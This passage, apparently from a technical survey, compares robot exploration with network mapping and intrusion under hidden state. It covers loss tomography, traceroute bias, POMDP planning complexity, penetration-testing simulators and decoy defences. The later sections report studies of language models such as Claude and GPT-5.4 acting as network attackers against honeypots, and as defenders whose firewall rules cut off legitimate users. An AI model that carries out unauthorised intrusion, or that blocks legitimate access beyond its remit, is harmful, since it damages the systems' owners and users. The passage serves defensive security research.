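The rate for each private link is then 0.812 ÷ 0.855 = 0.95. With 1,000 packets, the estimate for the shared link would typically be off by about one percentage point, hardly more than the error from counting the packets at the fork.

The same calculation can reveal part of the layout. Suppose there are three receivers, and it gives 0.855 for the first and second but 0.95 for either of them paired with the third. The first two must share more of their route with each other than with the third, so the third branches off earlier.

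An observer can't detect a router where nothing branches, however much data they collect. Two links in a row that deliver 96% and 93.75% of packets have a combined rate of 0.96 × 0.9375 = 0.9. The receivers get the same pattern of packets as they would from a single link that delivers 90%, which is another case of state aliasing. A fork can also be undetectable if the shared link never loses a packet, because the calculation then gives 1, as it does for two separate paths.

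*A Network Coding Approach to Loss Tomography* (2010) shows that observers can distinguish more of these cases if routers combine packets in known ways. But that requires cooperation from inside the network, which tomography was supposed to avoid. The basic method also assumes that links lose packets independently. If a power cut causes losses on both private links at once, the calculation will wrongly attribute those losses to the shared link.

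### What a few vantage points miss

A map can be wrong even if every trace in it is accurate. In the late 1990s, researchers reported that the number of links per router followed a *power law*: the share of routers with k links is proportional to k raised to a negative power, so most routers have very few links and a few have a great many. The evidence came from traces, and in *Sampling Biases in IP Topology Measurements*, Lakhina, Byers and colleagues (2002) suspected that the tracing itself might have produced the pattern.

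They generated a random network of 100,000 nodes with an average of 15 links each. Because the links were placed at random, most nodes had close to the average and none had vastly more. They then found the shortest paths from one node to 1,000 others and kept only the links on those paths. The number of links per node on the resulting map closely resembled a power law, and the map was still misleading when they used five or ten sources. When they repeated the experiment on a network that did follow a power law, the map also resembled one. A power law on the map was therefore weak evidence of one in the network.

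The problem was that the map included most of the links of nodes near the source, but only a small fraction of the links of most other nodes. The researchers had first wondered whether shortest paths favour well-connected nodes, but the nodes on the map were fairly typical. The uneven coverage of links gave them a way to distinguish maps of the two kinds of network. When they applied it to several well-known internet maps, they found strong evidence of sampling bias.

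Achlioptas, Kempe and colleagues, in *On the Bias of Traceroute Sampling*, proved that this happens even in a random network where every node has the same number of links. They assumed that one source traces a shortest path to every other node. If every node has ten links, their formula gives the following:

| Links visible on the map | Share of nodes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% |
| 2 | 8.9% |
| 3 | 5.0% |
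| 4 to 6 | 8.6% |
| 7 to 9 | 5.2% |
| All 10 | 1.4% |

In a network of n nodes with ten links each, a map built from the paths from one source contains every node but only about a fifth of the links. The network has 5n links, since each link joins two nodes, but the paths form a tree, which has only n − 1. The few nodes that keep all ten links on the map look like hubs, although every node in the network has ten.

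Studies disagree about how much this affects real maps. *Dynamical Phenomena on Complex Networks* argues that such distortion arises only when the true network has no large hubs and the traces come from very few sources. *Bias reduction in traceroute sampling* (2007) mentions experiments in which a large enough set of monitors could distinguish the two kinds of network. But *Accuracy and Scaling Phenomena in Internet Mapping* found that even when the network does follow a power law, tracing from a few sources can give a badly wrong estimate of its exponent, and that the number of sources needed grows in proportion to the average number of links. Achlioptas and colleagues knew of no earlier mapping study with more than 12 sources, so CAIDA's 369 monitors are a large improvement.

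A robot also observes nearby things best, but it can move to the other end of a building and look from there. A network observer confined to one vantage point has the same blind spots no matter how many probes it sends.

### Walking and querying

For a robot, the distance to the next frontier can matter as much as what it expects to find there. Distance matters much less when probing a network, because sending a message to another continent takes about as much effort as sending one to the next street. Theorists study these as separate problems on a graph, which is a set of nodes connected by links.

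The robot's problem is called *online graph exploration*. An agent starts at one node and has to visit all the others and return. It learns a node's links and their lengths only when it arrives there. Researchers compare the total distance it travels, counting repeat crossings, with the length of the shortest tour it could plan from a full map. The worst-case ratio between the two is the *competitive ratio*.

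If all links have the same length, the agent can go forward until it reaches a dead end, then back up to the last unexplored turning. This takes 2(n − 1) steps. Any complete tour of three or more nodes takes at least n steps, so the agent walks less than twice as far as necessary.

When lengths differ, the agent can waste much more effort. If it follows the simplest frontier rule and always goes to the nearest unvisited node, it may travel on the order of log n times the ideal distance. An analysis from 1977 showed that this rule never does worse than that, and no method had a better general guarantee until November 2026. That month, *Sublogarithmic Online Graph Exploration* (Baligács, 2026) and *A Sublogarithmic Competitive Algorithm for Online Graph Exploration* (Klimm, 2026) both presented methods that keep the ratio of distance traveled to the ideal on the order of log n ÷ log log n.

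The improvement matters only for enormous graphs. For a million nodes, the main term of Klimm's bound, 2 ln n ÷ ln ln n, is about 10.5, the same as the old bound for the nearest-node rule. Baligács (2026) proved in *A lower bound of 4 for online graph exploration* that no deterministic method can guarantee a ratio below 4. Whether any method can guarantee a fixed ratio on every graph has been an open question since 1994.

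Mapping a network from probes is a *graph reconstruction* problem. The prober can query the distance between any two nodes without moving, and every query counts the same. The obvious method is to query every pair and draw a link wherever the distance is 1. For a million nodes, that takes about 500 billion queries.

Some graphs can be mapped only by checking pairs of nodes one at a time. *Near-Linear Query Complexity for Graph Inference* (2014) gives the example of a hub that links to every other node, with perhaps one extra link between two of the outer nodes. Any two outer nodes are at distance 2 unless that link joins them, so each distance query can check only one pair for the link.

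If every node has only a few links, an observer can map the network with far fewer queries by using landmarks. With a million nodes, it could choose about 1,000 landmarks and query the distance from each one to every node, which takes about a billion queries. It then groups the nodes by their nearest landmark, with some overlap so that no link falls between groups, and checks every pair within each group. If each group has about 1,000 nodes, this adds roughly half a billion queries. For n nodes, the total grows roughly as n^(3/2).

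*Better Bounds For Graph Reconstruction* (Buraczewski and Gawrychowski, 2026) divides the groups into ever smaller ones, which reduces the growth in the number of queries to about n^(4/3). For a million nodes, n^(4/3) is 100 million, though the method's additional factors could be large at that size. Any method needs at least on the order of n log n queries. If each query returned the whole shortest path, as traceroute approximately does, the number needed would grow only slightly faster than n.

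These results assume that the observer can measure the distance between any two nodes. In a real network, it can usually trace paths only from machines it has permission to use. If two routers are equally far from the only vantage point, no shortest path from that point uses a direct link between them, so tracing shortest paths will never reveal the link.

### When the agent needs a foothold

An agent that has to gain a foothold before it can observe the next part of a network is more like the robot than the prober. In Schwartz's example with eleven machines, the agent can reach two of the subnetworks only through a machine in a third, so it can't probe them until it controls that machine. In online graph exploration, too, the agent learns which links leave a node only by going there.

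Mapping a network and exploring a physical space differ in how much effort it takes to go back. Backtracking accounts for much of a robot's effort in exploring, and Baligács's proof of the lower bound of 4 relies on it. An intruder who keeps every foothold avoids this effort, as in Hoffmann's Canadian Hacker Problem.

This makes a large difference in theory. Suppose the agent can see in advance how much effort it will take to enter each neighbouring machine, and that moving between machines it already controls takes none. Then it can always choose the new machine that takes the least effort to enter. This is Prim's algorithm, a standard method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects an entire graph. The agent uses no more effort than it would with a complete map, so its competitive ratio is 1, compared with at least 4 for the robot.

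Real intruders face a harder problem because they can't see in advance how much effort each step will take or which exploits will work. They also usually want to reach a particular machine rather than all of them. With a map, an agent could go straight to that machine, but without one it may have to search most of the network first. Defenders may also remove a foothold, which would make it hard to regain access to parts of the network the intruder had already reached.

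### Distance, continuity and position

Physical space has a geometry that helps robots catch mistakes. If a table is 3 metres from the door and 4 metres from the window, the door and window can't be more than 7 metres apart. A robot can use many such limits to reject a false loop closure. Network distances provide weaker checks. Routing policies can send traffic along a longer path than necessary, and a reply may take a different path from the probe, so the distance from A to B may differ from that from B to A.

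Physical space is also continuous. When a camera moves ten centimetres, most of the picture stays the same, and a laser beam that reaches a wall shows that the path to it was clear. Neighbouring network addresses may have nothing in common. One can belong to a printer and the next to a payroll server, and a reply from the printer reveals little about what the server is running. An observer can use an administrator's habits to make predictions about nearby addresses, but it has to learn those habits first, whereas walls and floors behave much the same in every building.

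A program exploring a network can track its position more easily than a robot exploring a physical space. Error in the robot's estimated pose affects everything it adds to its map, and much of the work in SLAM is correcting that error. A program can read its own address exactly, and the address doesn't drift as the program runs commands. When the program returns to a host, it can usually confirm from the host's name or keys that it is the same one. But the program may not know where its own host lies in the network's topology, such as which firewalls separate it from the machines it is trying to reach.

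## Is hidden state easier to handle in a network than in a physical scene?

Some kinds of hidden state are easier to handle in a network than in a physical scene, because a program reads exact characters and knows which commands it has sent, while a robot works from blurred measurements and its wheels slip. But networks also produce a great many observations that carry no information about the hidden state, and planning theory indicates that these are a bigger problem than noisy observations.

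### Noise and near misses

*Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) names noisy sensing, imperfect control and a changing environment as defining features of many robot tasks. A robot reaching for a cup may misjudge its position, have its view blocked by another object, or lose its grip. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* (Kurniawati, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has to move an oil container without knowing how full it is. A nearly empty container may fall over when the robot tries to pick it up from the side.

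Replies from a network contain few errors of this sort. The usual problems are that no reply arrives or that a firewall replies in place of the server.

A robot can reduce random errors by averaging repeated measurements. If each laser reading of a distance is off by about 3 cm and the errors are independent, the average of 100 readings is off by about 3 ÷ √100 = 0.3 cm. Repetition helps less in a network, because a probe sent straight after a failed one usually fails too. It can't fix all of a robot's errors either, since a laser that passes through a glass door will miss the door every time.

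The hidden state of a network is also discrete. A host's operating system comes from a short list, and one accurate reply can rule out all the others. A robot's position can take any value in a range, so the robot can narrow its belief about where it is but never settle on an exact point. Robot designers sometimes create such lists themselves. Lauri and colleagues describe an early indoor robot whose designers divided its possible positions into a grid and reduced its sensor readings to labels such as "wall" and "door open".

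The drawback of discreteness is that being almost right doesn't help. A robot hand that is two millimetres off target may still grip the cup, but a password with one wrong character is rejected just like a random one.

### How much harder planning becomes

Theorists measure how hard a planning problem is by how quickly the computation needed to solve it grows with the problem's size. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) compares three versions of one problem. In each, the planner knows all the probabilities and wants the best policy for a limited number of steps.

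- If the agent can observe the state, the planner can find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.
- If observations reveal only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete. That makes it one of the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.
- If the agent receives no observations at all, the problem is NP-complete, which is hard but probably easier than PSPACE-complete.

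Planning is easier when the agent can't observe anything, because the plan is a single list of actions and checking a proposed list is quick. An agent that can observe may do better, but its plan needs a branch for each possible observation. With two possible observations at each of 20 steps, the plan has 2²⁰, or about a million, branches.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, even after unlimited computation in advance, an agent most likely couldn't follow the best policy using only polynomial time and memory during the run. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) note in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* that the problem remains PSPACE-hard when observations are deterministic, so exact replies don't remove the difficulty.

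In the tiger puzzle from the planning experiments, the number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of steps. The puzzle has three actions and two observations, and a plan for several steps consists of a first action and a shorter plan to follow after each observation. There are therefore 3 plans for one step, 3 × 3² = 27 for two, 3 × 27² = 2,187 for three, and about 14.3 million for four. Exact methods can discard most of these plans, but Lauri and colleagues still recommend these methods only for problems with up to a few dozen states. According to Kurniawati, a method that plans from a sample of beliefs made POMDPs practical for robots. It found a good policy for a problem with 870 states in about 50 hours, when most test problems had fewer than 30 states.

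These are worst-case results, so a particular network or building may be much easier. One easier class is problems with deterministic actions and observations, which Michael Littman studied in his 1996 doctoral thesis and Bonet studied again in *Deterministic POMDPs Revisited* (2009). The only uncertainty in these problems is about the starting state. Each action takes each possible state to exactly one next state, and observations can only rule states out, so the number of possible states never grows. *A Finite-State Controller Based Offline Solver for Deterministic POMDPs* (2025) points out that once a single state is left, the remaining task is an ordinary shortest-path problem.

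Littman showed that deciding whether a policy of polynomial length can avoid all costs is NP-complete for these problems. Bonet proved a similar result for deciding whether a plan can reach a goal with certainty, provided that no action can lead back to an earlier state. An action may still leave the state unchanged. For POMDPs in general, deciding whether such a plan exists is EXPTIME-complete, so it provably takes exponential time in the worst case. An intruder who never loses access meets Bonet's condition if exploits always give the same result, because each successful exploit adds to the intruder's access and a failed one changes nothing.

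The comparison favours networks less than it appears to. Bonet measures a problem's size by its number of states, and ten hosts with eight possible configurations each have 8¹⁰, or about 1.1 billion, combinations. Some idealised physical problems also belong to the easier class, such as Bonet's example of a robot with perfect sensing that has to cross a grid where some squares may be blocked.

Real networks are not fully deterministic, but *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) defines a broader class of models that allows some randomness. In a posterior-deterministic POMDP, the current state, action and observation together determine the next state, so an agent that knows the state at one point will know it from then on. An exploit that sometimes fails at random still fits the definition if the agent can tell whether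 it worked. The definition excludes a robot whose wheels may slip without its noticing, and a network where an administrator may change a password without the agent seeing it.

For this class, Fijalkow and colleagues give an algorithm that calculates the best possible chance of ever reaching a target, to any desired accuracy. Their theorem does not guarantee that the calculation will be fast. For POMDPs in general, no algorithm can guarantee an answer even to within one third.

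### When observations reveal enough

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, re-examined the 1987 hardness proofs and noticed that in the simpler of the constructions, the agent learns nothing at all about the hidden state. They asked how hard planning remains if every observation is at least somewhat informative. Their condition, called γ-observability, applies to every pair of beliefs b and b′:

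‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁

Ob gives the probability of each possible observation under belief b, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. The condition requires that when two beliefs differ a lot, their observation probabilities do too.

Suppose a door sensor is right 90% of the time. Certainty that the door is open and certainty that it is shut differ by |1 − 0| + |0 − 1| = 2. The predicted sensor readings differ by |0.9 − 0.1| + |0.1 − 0.9| = 1.6, so γ is 1.6 ÷ 2 = 0.8. For a sensor that is right only half the time, γ is 0.

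If γ is above zero and stays fixed as problems get larger, Golowich and colleagues' method finds a nearly optimal policy in quasipolynomial time, which is slower than polynomial time but far faster than exponential time. For a problem of size n = 1,000, the quasipolynomial n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, whereas the exponential 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹. It works because informative observations soon outweigh a mistaken starting belief, so the planner needs only a short window of recent events. The method works without assumptions about what actions do. Golowich and colleagues also proved that a polynomial-time method is impossible if a standard conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is true. If the only requirement is that every two individual states produce different observations, planning can still take exponential time.

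A network fails this condition even if every reply is accurate. If an agent probes host A, and host B's software has no effect on A's reply, two beliefs that differ only about B's software predict the same observation, so γ is 0. A robot that can see only one room of a building fails in the same way, even if its sensor is flawless. A sensor that covers the whole environment can satisfy the condition even if it is noisy.

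Dobson and colleagues use a weaker condition called decodability. It requires a rule that guesses the whole state from one observation and is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is. Their planning method also runs in quasipolynomial time for a fixed ρ, but the exponent grows in proportion to 1/ρ. If a network has ten hosts with eight possible configurations each, a probe that fully reveals one host leaves 8⁹, or about 134 million, possibilities for the others. No rule can then guarantee a ρ above 1 in 134 million, so the method would take far too long to be practical.

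All these results assume that the planner is given the rules. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that have to learn the rules over repeated attempts. The paper calls an environment weakly revealing if the observations over m consecutive steps can distinguish any two mixtures of states that have no state in common. In such an environment, the number of attempts needed is polynomial in the number of states and observations but exponential in m. Some exponential growth is unavoidable, because with A actions the worst case takes on the order of A^(m−1) attempts. With 96 actions, that is about 9,000 attempts for m = 3 and 85 million for m = 5. The computation between attempts can also take exponential time.

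The closest match to probing hosts one at a time is the model in *Near-Optimal Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Partial Online State Information* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023). The state is a list of elements, such as the conditions of several radio channels. Before each action, the agent chooses which elements to look at and sees those exactly. Shi and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the number of attempts the agent needs to piece together the whole state by checking different elements in turn grows exponentially with the number of steps in each attempt, even if it may look at all the elements but one before each action.

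Learning becomes manageable in their model if each element changes independently and the agent is restricted in how it adapts its queries, or if the agent gets noisy hints about the elements it didn't check. Hosts with separate owners may change almost independently. When one administrator updates several hosts together, their changes are not independent, but the version on one host is a hint about the others.

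### Combination locks

The exponential lower bounds come from a construction that works like a combination lock. At each step, one particular action keeps the environment in a good state, and any other action puts it in a bad state for the rest of the attempt. The observations are the same in both states until the end, when the agent receives a reward only if the state is still good. Each failed attempt therefore rules out only the sequence of actions the agent tried.

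A lock with ten buttons and a four-digit code has 10⁴ = 10,000 possible codes. If all of them are equally likely and the user never repeats a guess, finding the right one takes on average

(10,000 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5,000.5 tries

Suppose instead that the lock clicks after each correct digit, and the user starts again after the first wrong one. At each position, the user presses an average of 4.5 wrong digits before finding the right one. The total is

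4 × 4.5 + 1 = 19 tries

A fifth digit raises the first average to 50,000.5 and the second to 23.5. Even if the click were right only 90% of the time, the user could repeat each test a few times and go with the majority. This is why noisy feedback does much less damage than no feedback in these results.

An unknown credential is a real example of the lock without a click. But the lower bound applies only when an agent has to guess and every sequence is equally likely, so it doesn't apply to a factory password or to one the agent can find in a file.

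Breaking into a network usually takes several steps, and many of them give a clear sign when they succeed. An agent that gains a foothold knows at once that the exploit worked and can continue from there, so it doesn't have to guess the whole route before learning whether the first step was right.

### A simulation that rewards taking notes

The experiments of Simon, Libin and Mees show how well an agent can do when each observation reveals little, but what it reveals stays true. Their simulator, StochNASim, extends Schwartz's simulator. In each attempt, the agent has to gain full control of two sensitive hosts in a new network. There are two possible operating systems, two services and two background processes. A scan is always accurate and takes 1 point off the agent's score. An exploit takes off 3 points and works 90% of the time if the host has the right combination of operating system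 and service. Gaining control of a sensitive host adds 100 points.

Observations show only the latest result, and in them a missing service looks the same as one the agent has never checked for, since both appear as zero. The most successful version of the learning algorithm received a running record alongside the latest observation. The rule for updating the record was simply to keep the larger of the old and new values:

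new record = max(old record, latest observation)

This version learned fastest. A transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, came second and took twice as many steps. Simon and colleagues gave each method 250 trials to find its best settings, so careless tuning is unlikely to explain the gap.

The transformer version eventually needed about as few steps as the version with the record, but it learned to try every exploit in turn without ever scanning. The version with the record scanned first and then chose an exploit that matched what it found.

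Brute force did reasonably well because the hosts varied so little. Suppose the four combinations of operating system and service are equally likely, and ignore the 10% of exploits that fail by chance. Trying the exploits in turn takes 2.5 attempts on average, at a cost of 2.5 × 3 = 7.5. Scanning for the operating system and service, then using the right exploit, costs 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. With ten operating systems and ten services, brute force would cost 50.5 × 3 = 151.5 on average, while scanning first would still cost 5. The simulator therefore probably understates how much an agent gains from scanning before it attacks.

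Simon and colleagues also trained the version of the agent with the record on four fixed networks. It averaged 195 on those four but failed badly on 100 new ones. When it trained on a new network every time, it scored 167 on both familiar and unfamiliar networks. With only four networks to learn, the agent could memorise what was hidden in each instead of inferring it.

The record stays accurate only if facts don't go out of date and scans never report something that isn't there. If each scan had a 5% chance of reporting a service that didn't exist, ten independent scans would add it to the record with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The update rule could never remove it, but an agent that updated a probability by Bayes' rule could recover from the same mistake.

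### How closely real networks match the simulator

Real scans are often accurate when they get a full reply from a familiar service, and an administrator's listing is usually even more accurate. The simulator is least realistic when a scan gets no reply, which in a real network can happen because of a firewall or a brief fault as well as an absent service.

An agent's record is more likely to be out of date the longer the agent stays and the more often the recorded facts change. Suppose an agent has recorded one setting on each of 100 hosts, and each setting independently has a 1% chance per day of changing. The chance that the whole record is still correct is about 96% after an hour and about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) after a day. Facts about a building also change at different rates, since its walls last for decades while the people in it move every few seconds. Simon and colleagues warn that their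 record could become brittle in a network where hosts shut down or firewall rules change partway through.

Experiments are easier to repeat in a network. A researcher can restore a saved copy of a virtual machine and run the test again from the same state, whereas a robot that has spilled the oil can't put the container back as it was. This helps a lot during training, although Simon and colleagues note that resetting virtual machines for every attempt is slow, which is one reason researchers use simulators. The learning results above measure how many attempts an agent needs, but an intruder can't reset a live network and may get only one attempt.

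Gathering information has drawbacks in both settings. Lauri and colleagues describe a robot that uses its first few pushes to find an object's centre of mass, and a self-driving car that slows down at a junction to find out what pedestrians intend. The robot and the car can measure the time they lose. A network probe takes a fraction of a second, but it may alert a defender, usually without the agent knowing. StochNASim applies a fixed penalty for each scan and has no defenders who respond, so its agents never face this hidden risk.

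### Which hidden facts are easier

For an agent with the right login, software and settings in a network are easier to handle than the inside of a machine in a physical scene. Their values are exact, come from a limited set, and usually stay the same for longer than it takes to read them. A plain list of findings may be all the memory the agent needs.

Finding hosts can be easier or harder than finding hidden objects. In a small network, an agent can check every address in seconds, while a robot would have to open every cupboard. But a host with a random IPv6 address is harder to find, because probing a neighbouring address gives no hint that it is near. A robot searching a room can rule out a whole shelf at a glance.

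The two settings are closer in difficulty when it comes to connections. Neither a robot at a closed door nor a program outside a firewall can observe what is on the other side. The robot can at least see that there is a door, but the program usually finds out at once whether it has got through, and it can go back without effort.

Random credentials are harder to infer than anything a robot normally has to work out, because a failed login doesn't show how close the guess was. An agent has to find the credential somewhere else or do without it.

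A program running inside a host can easily list the host's running processes, but if it checks once a minute, it will miss most processes that last only a second, because they start and stop between checks, unless the host logs them. A camera pointed at a room records people as they come and go.

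## What happens when the network changes or misleads the observer?

Any recorded fact about a network can become outdated before an agent uses it, just as a list of running processes can. An administrator may change a setting, or a service may move while the agent is still scanning. Someone may also have planted the information to mislead the agent.

### How quickly a record goes out of date

The simulated networks of Simon and colleagues never changed on their own, so an agent could trust its notes for a whole run. Schwartz, Kurniawati and El-Mahassni (2020), in *POMDP + Information-Decay*, added a defender who undoes the tester's work. The tester can't see this defender, so the model reduces the defender to one number, the *decay factor* d. At each step, every fact that the tester is neither checking nor changing has probability d of switching to another value. If a fact has only two possible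 values, such as whether a port is open or closed, the chance that a record is right k steps after the last check is

½ + ½ × (1 − 2d)ᵏ

With d = 0.05, the record has a 95% chance of being correct after one step, 67% after ten and 52% after thirty. With d = 0.5, it is no better than a coin toss after one step.

The researchers tried this on two small problems. In the first, which has 3,072 states, the tester tries to take control of one host without knowing its operating system or which ports are open. The second has two machines and 128 states, and the tester needs at least five steps to steal the data. One simulated defender acted at random. In the second problem, the tester also faced a defender that planned its moves using a monitor that was right 90% of the time. Each test consisted of 1,000 runs of up to 100 steps.

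Testers that allowed for their knowledge to decay did much better against both defenders than a standard POMDP planner, which assumed that nothing changed unless it made the change itself. They always got the data against the planning defender. With no defender, allowing for decay did little harm until d reached about 0.5. Above that, the tester wasted many steps repeating itself.

The researchers had picked the best d for each defender, which could have made the results look better than they should. But a version that learned d during the attack did about as well. They also gave one tester the planning defender's strategy and told it each of the defender's moves in advance. That tester did better than the other two against the planning defender, but worse than both against the random one.

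Networks rarely change this fast on their own. If a setting has a 1% chance of changing per day and an agent sends one probe a second, d is about 0.0000001 per probe.

The model also lets each fact change independently. In practice, replacing a machine can change its operating system, open ports and passwords at once.

### No view of the whole network at one instant

An agent that scans a network while it is changing can receive accurate replies that together describe a state the network was never in. Suppose an administrator moves a web service from host A to host B during a scan. If the agent checks A before the move and B after it, it finds the service on both hosts. If it checks B before the move and A after it, it finds the service on neither.

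Machines on a network have no perfectly shared clock, so they can't all record their state at exactly the same moment. The state also includes messages that one machine has sent and another has not yet received. In 1985, K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published a method for getting a usable picture anyway:

1. One machine records its own state, then sends a special message, called a marker, along each of its outgoing connections before sending anything else.
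2. When another machine receives its first marker, it records its own state and sends markers in the same way.
3. Each machine also records the messages that arrive on each of its other incoming connections after it has recorded its state, until a marker arrives there too. These messages were in transit.

The result, called a snapshot, is a state that the system could have passed through during the recording, though it may never have done so. A snapshot is enough to detect lasting conditions, such as a set of programs that are all waiting for one another.

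The method works only if every connection delivers messages in order and every machine cooperates. An outsider who sends probes has neither guarantee, so they can only scan quickly and check again.

Chandy and Lamport compared recording the overall state of a distributed system to photographing migrating birds that fill too much of the sky for one picture. The photographers have to combine several pictures taken at different moments, and the birds move between pictures. A robot searching a building room by room has the same problem if someone walks from a room it hasn't searched into one it has. Within a single room, one camera image avoids most of the problem.

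### When a machine looks healthy from one side

Parts of a network can also have conflicting evidence about whether a machine is working. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) describes a machine with a faulty processor core that still answers pings and passes its health check. The monitoring system reports it as healthy, but the programs that depend on it become extremely slow. Huang and colleagues named this *gray failure* and defined it by the difference between what the monitoring system and the programs observe. According to *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), Huang and colleagues identified it as the cause of most cloud incidents.

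*Muslim* (2026) describes an Arabic voice assistant for questions about Islam that runs on a different host from its website. If the assistant's host stops responding, the website still returns its normal success code. This is a case of state aliasing, because someone who checks the website, however often, gets the same reply whether or not the assistant is working.

The assistant's host regularly sends a message, called a heartbeat, to a separate monitor. If the messages stop, the monitor detects that something is wrong. The system also distinguishes a third condition, in which the assistant is running but has not registered with the part of the system that carries audio. Heartbeats can't reveal errors that the assistant suppresses to keep a conversation going, so the developers collect those separately.

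Physical machines can fail in a similar way. A car with a worn clutch may idle normally and then struggle on a hill. The driver has to test the function that matters, just as an agent would have to start a conversation with the assistant rather than just load its website.

### Decoys and changing addresses

A *honeypot* is a decoy host with no legitimate use, so anyone who connects to it is suspect. Defenders can also plant false passwords and files. If a network has 10 real hosts and 30 decoys that give the same replies, a host that replies has a 25% chance of being real. An intruder who tries three hosts at random has about a 1% chance of avoiding every decoy.

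*Moving-target defence* changes addresses, passwords or other settings so that an observer's accurate information goes out of date sooner. A new address protects a host only if the subnet is too large to scan again quickly, as IPv6 subnets usually are.

Camouflage and decoys work in physical settings too. A moth on bark is hard to tell from the bark, and armies in the Second World War used inflatable tanks to deceive aerial observers. But an observer who can reach the tank can touch it and discover that it is rubber. Someone probing a network has no separate sense for checking whether a server is real, because the defender controls the replies and a decoy can run the same software as a real server.

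A moving obstacle is easier to follow than a host whose address changes. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second will be within 3 metres of their last position two seconds later, so a robot can limit its search to that area. When a host's new address is chosen at random, the old one doesn't help an observer predict it.

### Language models among decoys

Decoys work best on attackers who don't know the network. *Perry* (2025) tested several defences on emulated networks, including a 50-host copy of the one at Equifax, a credit bureau breached in 2017. Decoy hosts, passwords and data delayed a scripted attacker with no prior knowledge by 49%. The delay was only 2.5% for an attacker that already knew the layout, because it took all the real data before it touched a decoy. In another network, false information about the layout slowed this kind of attacker by 54.5%.

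The researchers also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025, as an attacker. It stole data in 2 of 10 runs without decoys and in none of 10 runs with each of three decoy arrangements. An attacker with a 20% success rate would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time, so each of the zero results could be due to chance. The clearer finding is that about 90% of the model's commands went to decoys.

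*AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3) on 15 web applications with known flaws. Each model had three attempts at each application.

| Defence | Combinations with a successful exploit | Actions spent on the decoy | Claims of success based on decoy evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 of 60 | – | – |
| 13 fixed decoys and traps | 29 of 60 | – | – |
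| Cowrie, a ready-made fake system | 19 of 60 | 15.6% | 28.9% |
| HoneyLLMd, which adapts its replies | 13 of 60 | 28.4% | 71.4% |
| AgentSnare | 0 of 60 | 49.9% | 89.5% |

The fixed traps made no difference. The models ignored six because those traps were irrelevant to what they were trying at the time, dropped five after one or two checks, and passed over the last two because they already had a working exploit.

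AgentSnare builds its decoy as the attacker explores. If the attacker opens a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model writes one that fits what the attacker seems to be looking for. Other software stores every invented fact so that later checks agree with it. In a separate test of 15 applications, an attacker could exploit 6 with no defence, 4 when a larger model invented each reply without such a store, and 1 when the model had one.

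The real applications stayed online with their flaws unfixed, so the fall from 29 to 0 measures the effect of deception, not repairs. But each attempt was limited to 200 actions, so every action used on the decoy left one fewer for the real target. An attacker allowed more actions might do better.

Warning an agent about decoys helps it only partly. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that an attack agent called Rouxii correctly identified 97% of known honeypots when given a list of clues, and 19% without one. When Wang and colleagues tested Rouxii with GPT-5.4, it exploited none of the applications protected by AgentSnare, compared with three when there was no defence. Decoy evidence was the basis for 77.6% of its success claims, compared with 96.5% for GPT-5.4 without the warning. Recognising a trap may not be enough either, as *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a finding by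 Prinos and colleagues that agents keep acting on traps they say they have recognised.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, separated the effect of a decoy from the effect of fixing the flaw. In the first tests, a small model ignored every decoy and used a real key that the server was leaking. Another small model then attacked three versions of the server, 20 times each. It stole the records in all 20 runs with the leak open, and in none with the leak closed or with a false key in place of the real one. The advantage of the false key over closing the leak was detection, because the defence identified and blocked the attacker in 19 of the 20 runs. In another test, a legitimate language-model agent used the false key even though it already had the right one, and the defence blocked that agent too.

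### Language models as defenders

An active defender can change the network while the attacker is working. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 as both attacker and defender. The attacker's goal was to capture flags, which are marked files on the target machines. With no defenders, it captured all six flags on a network of six hosts and 20 flags on a network of 30 hosts. With defenders on every host, it captured none on either network. When only one host had a defender, the attacker still captured 4 flags on the small network and 18 to 21 on the large one.

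We can learn little about hidden state from these results, because the defenders mostly blocked access. On the larger network, their firewall rules made every server unreachable, which would also shut out legitimate users on a real network. The defenders had administrative access to the hosts they protected, while the attacker had to discover the network.

On two more realistic ranges, the defender received a full description of the network and a 30-minute head start. On one of them, the attacker took no hosts, compared with 16 when there was no defender. But taking those 16 hosts required about 48 hours over five sessions, and the defended run lasted only seven hours. A smaller model acting as defender also kept the attacker out, even though it had put firewall rules on its own machine instead of the machines under attack. Existing protections, such as strong passwords, were mostly what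 stopped the attacker.

On the other range, the attacker took 6 hosts instead of 11, and the attack lasted 12 hours instead of 4. The defender changed the passwords, so any the attacker had found would no longer work. But it left the factory password on the monitoring system, whose logs had recorded the commands that set the new passwords. The attacker read the logs and got in again.

### What the defender can observe

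A defender usually knows the network but can't see the intruder. In the simulated networks of *Ask the Expert* (2026), the defender receives delayed, incomplete signs of the damage and never observes the attacker's location. *CSLE* (2026) uses only two hidden states, intrusion and no intrusion, but both can produce the same number of alerts, so a busy day can look like an attack.

Suppose 1% of a company's computers are infected. An alarm detects 90% of infected computers but also goes off for 5% of clean ones. The chance that a computer with an alarm is infected is

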